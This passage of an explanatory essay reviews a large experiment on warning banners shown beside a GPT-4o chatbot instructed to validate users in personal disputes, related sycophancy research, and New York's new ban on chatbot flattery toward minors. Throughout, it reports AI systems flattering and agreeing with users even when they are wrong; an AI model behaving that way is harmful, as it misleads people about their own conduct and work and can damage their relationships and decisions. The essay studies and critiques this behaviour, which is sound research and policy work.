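The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analysed answers from 2,610 of them. Each participant had been through a dispute much like one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in somebody else's business. Participants discussed their dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The chatbot was also instructed not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked about it.

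Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed:

- The first group saw no banner.
- The second saw an interaction notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The third saw a sycophancy notice, which said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The fourth saw the sycophancy notice plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

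Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how much they thought they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves.

### What the banners changed

The study reports its effects as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

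$$d = \frac{\text{average with banner} - \text{average without banner}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

The interaction notice made no detectable difference to any measure. The other two banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot:

| Opinion of the chatbot | Sycophancy notice | Notice plus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (belief in its integrity) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
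| Performance trust (belief in its ability) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | no significant change | −0.14 |

With about 650 people in each group, these figures have a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so the smallest drops are only just distinguishable from zero. Neither banner changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for.

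The effects on how people saw the conflict were even smaller. In the next table, a positive number means people felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Banner | Felt less in the right | More willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy notice | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
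| Notice plus harm | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All six intervals include zero, so the experiment did not show that any banner helps.

### The study's own rule for a null result

The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest improvement worth caring about was 0.15. They would count a comparison as a null result only if its whole interval lay below that, because failing to find a benefit doesn't show that there isn't one.

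By the published intervals, only two of the six comparisons pass: the effects of the interaction notice (at most 0.14) and of the notice plus harm (at most 0.09) on willingness to repair. The interaction notice's effect on feeling in the right falls exactly on the threshold. The sycophancy notice alone, which is probably closest to what a regulator would require, passes on neither outcome. The abstract's claim that such labels do not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence is fair, but the introduction's claim that they "do not reduce" it is stronger than the rule supports.

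With groups this large, a banner with no effect would pass the rule about three times in four. Only two of the six comparisons passed, which hints that some of the banners had a small effect. This evidence is weak because all six comparisons use the same group without a banner.

Whether 0.15 is a small margin depends on how much harm sycophancy does. Cheng and colleagues measured that harm in the same kind of live chat. If their groups were equal in size, their published intervals imply that sycophancy made people feel more in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations and less willing to make amends by about 0.26. The margin is about a quarter of the first effect but nearly three-fifths of the second, so a banner that restored half of people's lost willingness to make amends could count as having no meaningful effect.

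On the same rough conversion, the best guess is that the sycophancy notice undid about an eighth of the effect on feeling in the right and just under a quarter of the effect on repair. The upper ends of the intervals are about 30% and two-thirds, respectively. These shares may slightly understate how well the notice worked, because part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured came from the comparison chatbot's criticism, which no notice can supply.

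The contrast between changed opinions and unchanged influence is also less sharp than the paper's title implies. The sycophancy notice lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and the feeling of being in the right by nearly as much, 0.08, which wasn't. Detecting an effect of 0.08 reliably would take about 2,450 people per group, nearly four times as many as the study had. The contrast is much clearer for the notice plus harm, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 and left willingness to repair unchanged.

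### What one session with one chatbot leaves open

Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the sycophancy influenced people. It also couldn't test whether the banner would have made people discount sound advice just as much, which matters more for policy.

In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic in its language, but talking to it made people's choices more accurate where there was a right answer. It also made their choices more alike on average, whereas an echo chamber would have driven them apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence. The paper acknowledges that validation may have the stronger effect in other settings, such as politics and conflicts between groups, so its result doesn't cancel the findings about quarrels. Still, a banner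 that put people off an ordinary assistant could easily deprive them of good advice.

It is also hard to generalise from a single model that was instructed to take the user's side. However, Cheng and colleagues report that their sycophantic chatbot, on which this one was based, endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

The experiment covered only one chat, and the banner stayed the same throughout. Over months, users might stop noticing it, or they might gradually learn to watch for flattery. Participants also couldn't do much with the warning during the chat. The chatbot had instructions not to reveal its instructions, so asking it whether it was just being agreeable would have been a poor check.

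The experiment recorded only what participants thought and intended immediately after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a banner that made them feel guiltier would have been a mistake.

### Why distrust might not change the verdict

The researchers offer three explanations. The first is that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery affects their feelings. This fits the data fairly well, since the banners didn't change how understood and cared for people felt.

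The result also fits an older finding about flattery between people. The paper cites Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), from the *Journal of Marketing Research*, as evidence that flattery still shapes behaviour even when people recognise it as insincere. Chan and Sengupta describe this as a case of "dual attitudes", the idea that someone can hold a considered judgement and a more automatic one at the same time. A shopper may know that a shop assistant praises every customer's taste and still feel warmly towards the shop. However, feeling warmly towards a shop is different from judging your own conduct, and the chatbot experiment didn't measure automatic attitudes.

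The second explanation is that a general warning doesn't feel personal. People act on health risks when they think they are personally susceptible, and they tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A participant could read that the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong and reasonably think, "But I wasn't wrong." This explanation is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by comparing the fixed banner with one that refers to the user's own story.

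The third is that a label may give people a false sense of understanding how the system works, which made people rely more on AI advice in other research. This is the least convincing of the three here, because greater reliance should have moved people further towards the chatbot's view, but five of the six estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

A simpler possibility is that the warning lowered people's confidence a little but gave them nothing new to consider. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Someone who discounts such a reply completely still hasn't heard the other person's side, and is left with their own version of events, which probably favoured them already. Ibrahim, Cheng and their co-authors suggest changing the model so that it presents several perspectives, or asks questions before it validates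 anything.

Warnings have also had disappointing results in political conversations. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with sycophantic chatbots. Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, tested whether warning labels help in such discussions. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, they found that the labels did not reduce how overconfident sycophancy made people about what they know.

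These results seem to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's, where a short warning nearly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect on political views. The results probably differ because their chatbot was meant to change people's views, so warned participants had a reason to resist and could do so by keeping the views they had. A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what people already lean toward, so resisting it means arguing against themselves. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has yet compared the two cases using the same warning.

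### Warnings at the moment of flattery

Sycophancy does the most damage when users don't notice it, and they usually don't, according to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Noshin and colleagues' study, many of the Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy relied on knowledge they already had, but people in the middle of a quarrel seldom have a known answer to check the chatbot's response against.

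A warning that appears just after a flattering reply might therefore work better than a permanent banner. It could also be specific, for example by pointing out that the last three replies left out the sister's point of view. There seems to be no published test of such a warning. In everyday use it would need a detector, which would read private chats and raise some false alarms. An experiment wouldn't need one, because researchers who instruct a chatbot to flatter people already know when it is doing so. They could test timed warnings before anyone builds a detector.

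### Training people to ask for pushback

Users can also learn to get better answers from the model. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in prompt writing, which was either general or focused on sycophancy.

People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant built on their mistakes. After training, it copied wrong rankings less often and its advice improved. But users' errors still got into its answers and made people's final decisions worse. The study had 60 participants and its results are preliminary, so it gives little evidence about the size of the benefit. Unlike a banner, the training improved the advice itself and didn't depend on people discounting it afterwards.

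The content of the training matters a great deal. Teaching users to tell a model not to flatter them is a poor lesson, because such instructions help only moderately and sometimes backfire. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) got much better results by having models consider what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to near zero in six models without making them ignore genuine evidence. This method and the UK AI Security Institute's, which turns statements into questions, are simple enough to teach. But the tests measured models' answers, not whether ordinary users would remember the methods while upset.

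Short lessons may not be enough. The title of Puppart and Aru's 2025 study reports that a "short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations".

### Willingness to return

The sycophancy notice's best result was making people less inclined to use the chatbot again. By the same rough conversion as before, sycophancy raised willingness to return by about 0.3 standard deviations in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, and the notice lowered it by 0.15. The notice may therefore have removed about half of that increase.

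This is a real gain in user agency, because people chose whom to ask for advice knowing something relevant about the adviser. That choice could matter more over time than any one conversation, given how inclined people were to confide in a sycophantic chatbot by the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. A notice that changes the choice would have some value even if it never changed anyone's mind about a particular quarrel.

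The gain is modest, however. Participants stated an intention just after finishing a paid task, and that intention does nothing about the advice they had already received. Someone could decide never to use the chatbot again and still be certain that their sister owes them an apology. For an isolated person who was using the chatbot for comfort, staying away is an improvement only if they have someone else to talk to. A follow-up could ask participants a few months later whom they had consulted about their next dispute, to find out whether the warning had led them to turn to a friend, another chatbot or nobody.

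## New York's ban on chatbot flattery for minors

New York has restricted chatbot flattery of users under 18, while a sycophancy warning would leave the flattery in place and rely on users to discount it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The restriction applies whether or not the flattery is excessive, unlike China's clause on catering to users, which covers only excessive catering.

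### Which chatbots and which features

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion". The definition includes any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It therefore covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps designed for companionship.

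The law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots that offer only customer service, efficiency improvements, or research or technical help, provided they can't respond on other subjects. It has no exemption for education. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify as technical help, but a general assistant that a student uses for algebra would not.

Operators may not give minors a chatbot with features that do any of the following:

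- suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present replies as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals;
- "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user";
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond directly answering them;
- use health information or personal matters that the user shared over 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
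- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
- put user engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails;
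- produce sexually explicit material.

The restriction on memory may also reduce flattery, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models more often agreed inappropriately when they had a matching user profile.

### Proving that a user is an adult

The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. But the operator may offer the listed features only if it has also used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. It must give the restricted version to anyone whose age it hasn't checked, including adults.

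Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, operators may accept a user's stated age without checking it only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one way of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

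The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each flattering reply counted, 1,000 replies could bring penalties of up to $25 million. A court might instead count one violation for each user the operator offered the feature to.

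### From the attorneys general's letter to the bill

On 9 December 2025, a group of attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Replika (Attorneys General, 2025). New York's attorney general was one of the 42 who signed it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter defined a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example through overly flattering replies or by fuelling anger. It called sycophantic outputs dark patterns (designs that undermine people's autonomy) and said they had harmed children, the mentally ill and people with no prior vulnerability.

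Two of the letter's 16 demands involved informing users directly. One was for a clear warning about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs", permanently visible on the screen where people type. That wording doesn't mention sycophancy, so a company might claim to comply with a line like "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which Allan Brooks had on his screen for 300 hours.

The other demand, that companies promptly notify users exposed to harmful sycophantic outputs, is more promising. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it could have notified everyone who had used that version, without needing to judge individual chats. Those users would have known which days' advice to reread.

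The attorneys general also wanted companies to test products before release, publish the results, allow outside audits, make named executives responsible for sycophancy, and recall products they couldn't fix. Georgetown Law (2025) had proposed several of the same measures a month earlier, but thought companies were unlikely to adopt them voluntarily because the measures might conflict with how they make money.

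The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and warned that sycophantic outputs might already break state laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the New York bill on 27 January. She developed it with the office of Attorney General Letitia James and with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The announcement lists emotional connection, stored personal data, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm among the bill's targets, but not flattery, so it gives a court little help in interpreting the flattery clause.

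The flattery clause in the January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". In the Senate's first amended version, legislators dropped the reference to safety, a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I", and a right for injured people to sue. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

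### Three replies to a school essay

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo shows a general assistant her essay arguing that school should start later. It is an average essay. It uses a sleep study well, but the conclusion only repeats the introduction. She says she thinks the conclusion is strong. The assistant might give any of these replies:

| Reply | January draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate praise: "Your second paragraph uses the sleep study well." | Allowed | Probably allowed |
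| Inflated praise: "This is brilliant, university-level work." | Probably allowed, because her safety isn't at stake | Probably forbidden as flattery |
| Empty agreement: "You're right, the conclusion is strong." | Probably allowed, for the same reason | Probably forbidden as sycophancy |

These are guesses, because the law defines neither word. Flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise, so accurate praise would be allowed. But small changes could make even accurate praise unlawful. "I think your second paragraph uses the sleep study well" might count as the chatbot's own opinion. If the chatbot added that the user's writing had improved since last week's essay about her grandmother's death, it might be using a personal matter from an earlier session.

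It is also unclear whether a single flattering reply would violate the law. The law restricts "design features" that generate flattery, which suggests a tendency built into the product. But it also says "at any point" during an interaction, which suggests that one instance could count.

An enforcer would have trouble proving a case from one reply, since teachers disagree about essays and may reasonably praise a beginner for work they would criticise in a stronger student. A pattern across many replies is much easier to show. The attorney general's office could give the assistant 100 essays that teachers had graded as good and 100 they had graded as weak. Suppose the assistant calls 90 of the good essays excellent, but also 80 of the weak ones. An essay it calls excellent then has only a 53% chance of being good, compared with 50% for any essay in the set. If the assistant called only 20 of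 the weak essays excellent, the chance would be 82%.

Empty agreement is easier to test. Testers could adapt the two-sided disputes in *ELEPHANT* by submitting the same essay twice, saying once that its conclusion is strong and once that it is weak, and counting how often the assistant agrees with both claims.

No assistant is likely to pass every such test, and the law does not set an acceptable failure rate. The attorney general may write rules to carry out the law and could use them to adopt a test and a threshold. Without these, as the policy analyst Justine Gluck told ABC News, it is hard to say "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

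### The case for the ban

Supporters argued mostly from the worst cases. Bloomberg Government reports that Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. Hochul also spoke of "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*). Such cases support the bans on encouraging self-harm and secrecy much more directly than the ban on flattery.

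Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) makes a better argument for restricting flattery and for including general assistants in the ban. It argues that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as a trusted friend's advice, and that persistent validation speeds up their attachment to the chatbot. This is plausible, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattering advice can change how people handle a quarrel. But those participants were adults, so the size of the effect on teenagers is unknown.

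A limit on flattery also benefits children who never read a warning. Ambrose, who opposes bans on sycophancy, argues that most users ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand them. That is a good reason to prefer changing the chatbot over adding a label.

### Vague terms and colder assistants

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that nobody could objectively determine when a reply prioritises flattery over safety. It quoted the January wording, which the legislature had already replaced. The objection is stronger against the final law, which covers more replies and still does not define its terms.

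Ambrose adds that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. This is a weak example, because politeness doesn't make a student think her conclusion is better than it is. Ambrose also points out that people prefer sycophantic models, but the study cited also found that flattery made people less willing to apologise. A student may well prefer a reply that calls her essay brilliant and hand in a worse essay because of it.

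The risk that the law will make assistants colder is more serious. A company can be fined for praising a student too much but not for discouraging one, so the assistant with the least legal risk would list faults and say little else. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but slightly more discouraging, which suggests that the problem is real. CCIA worries about special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. An accurate remark such as "You read four more words correctly this time" should still be lawful, but a cautious company might remove it too.

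In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business group, objected to an earlier draft and warned that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most. The group also wanted a defence against liability for chatbots that clearly disclose they are AI. That defence might be reasonable for the ban on pretending to be human, but it would defeat the purpose of the ban on flattery, because people who know they are talking to a machine are still swayed by its agreement.

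CCIA also proposed limiting the law's protections to children under 13, and predicted that the law would push minors towards unregulated foreign services. Some teenagers attached to a companion chatbot probably would switch, but a student who wants help with an essay has much less reason to.

### Age checks for adults

An operator can avoid age checks by giving everyone in New York the restricted version. But the rule restricts opinions, human characters and memory of personal matters as well as flattery, so an adult who wants an assistant to remember their diabetes, or to play a detective in a story, must first pass an age check. If the rule covered only flattery, many operators might give everyone the restricted version, since few adults would scan their face for flattery.

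Some age checks are less intrusive than others. Ambrose describes OpenAI's system, which estimates age from signals such as how old an account is and when its owner is active. Adults it mistakes for minors must take a selfie to prove their age. If such a system misjudged 5% of a service's 4 million adult users in New York, 200,000 people would have to take a selfie or lose features. New York's deletion rule reduces the privacy risk, but people still have to hand over the information first, and some who doubt that the check is anonymous will stop asking about health problems or their sexuality.

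Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's, so adults wouldn't have to do anything. This is much better for adults' privacy, but it protects only children whose parents set it up. It also wouldn't satisfy New York's law by itself, because an unmarked device doesn't show that its user is an adult.

### Notices, published tests and limits on behaviour

A state that wants to deal with sycophancy can require a notice, require published test results, or limit the behaviour itself:

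| | Notice to users | Published test results | Limit on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A true statement about the system | Agreed tests, repeated after significant updates | A definition, a test and a threshold, plus age checks if it protects only minors |
| Who bears the burden | Users, who must spot flattery and discount it | Developers and independent testers | Providers, and adults who must prove their age |
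| Agency of adults | Helps a little in deciding whether to return, but hardly changes their view of a quarrel | Helps them choose an assistant, if someone makes the scores easy to compare | More honest advice if it covers them, but less choice |
| Agency of minors | Little evidence, and they must understand the notice | Helps mainly through parents and schools | More honest feedback without having to recognise flattery, but no say in the matter |

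Limiting behaviour may be the best option for the agency of the student in Buffalo, even though it takes a choice away. She asked about her essay because she wanted to know how good it was, and an assistant that praises almost everything can't tell her. The argument is weaker for an adult who has just lost a parent and knowingly asks for comfort, not a frank assessment. A restriction that treated a comforting reply as sycophancy would override a choice the person understood.

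Published tests for flattery would support either a notice or a limit. They also require no age checks and leave adults free to pick a warmer assistant. But a score doesn't protect a child whose school or parents never look at it, and a developer can publish a bad result without improving its chatbot.

New York could reduce the burden on adults by regulating flattery separately from the other restricted features. It could require assistants to give accurate feedback to users of any age who ask for an assessment, which would need no age check. Adults could still ask for encouragement instead. It would be harder to decide whether a 15-year-old could do the same.
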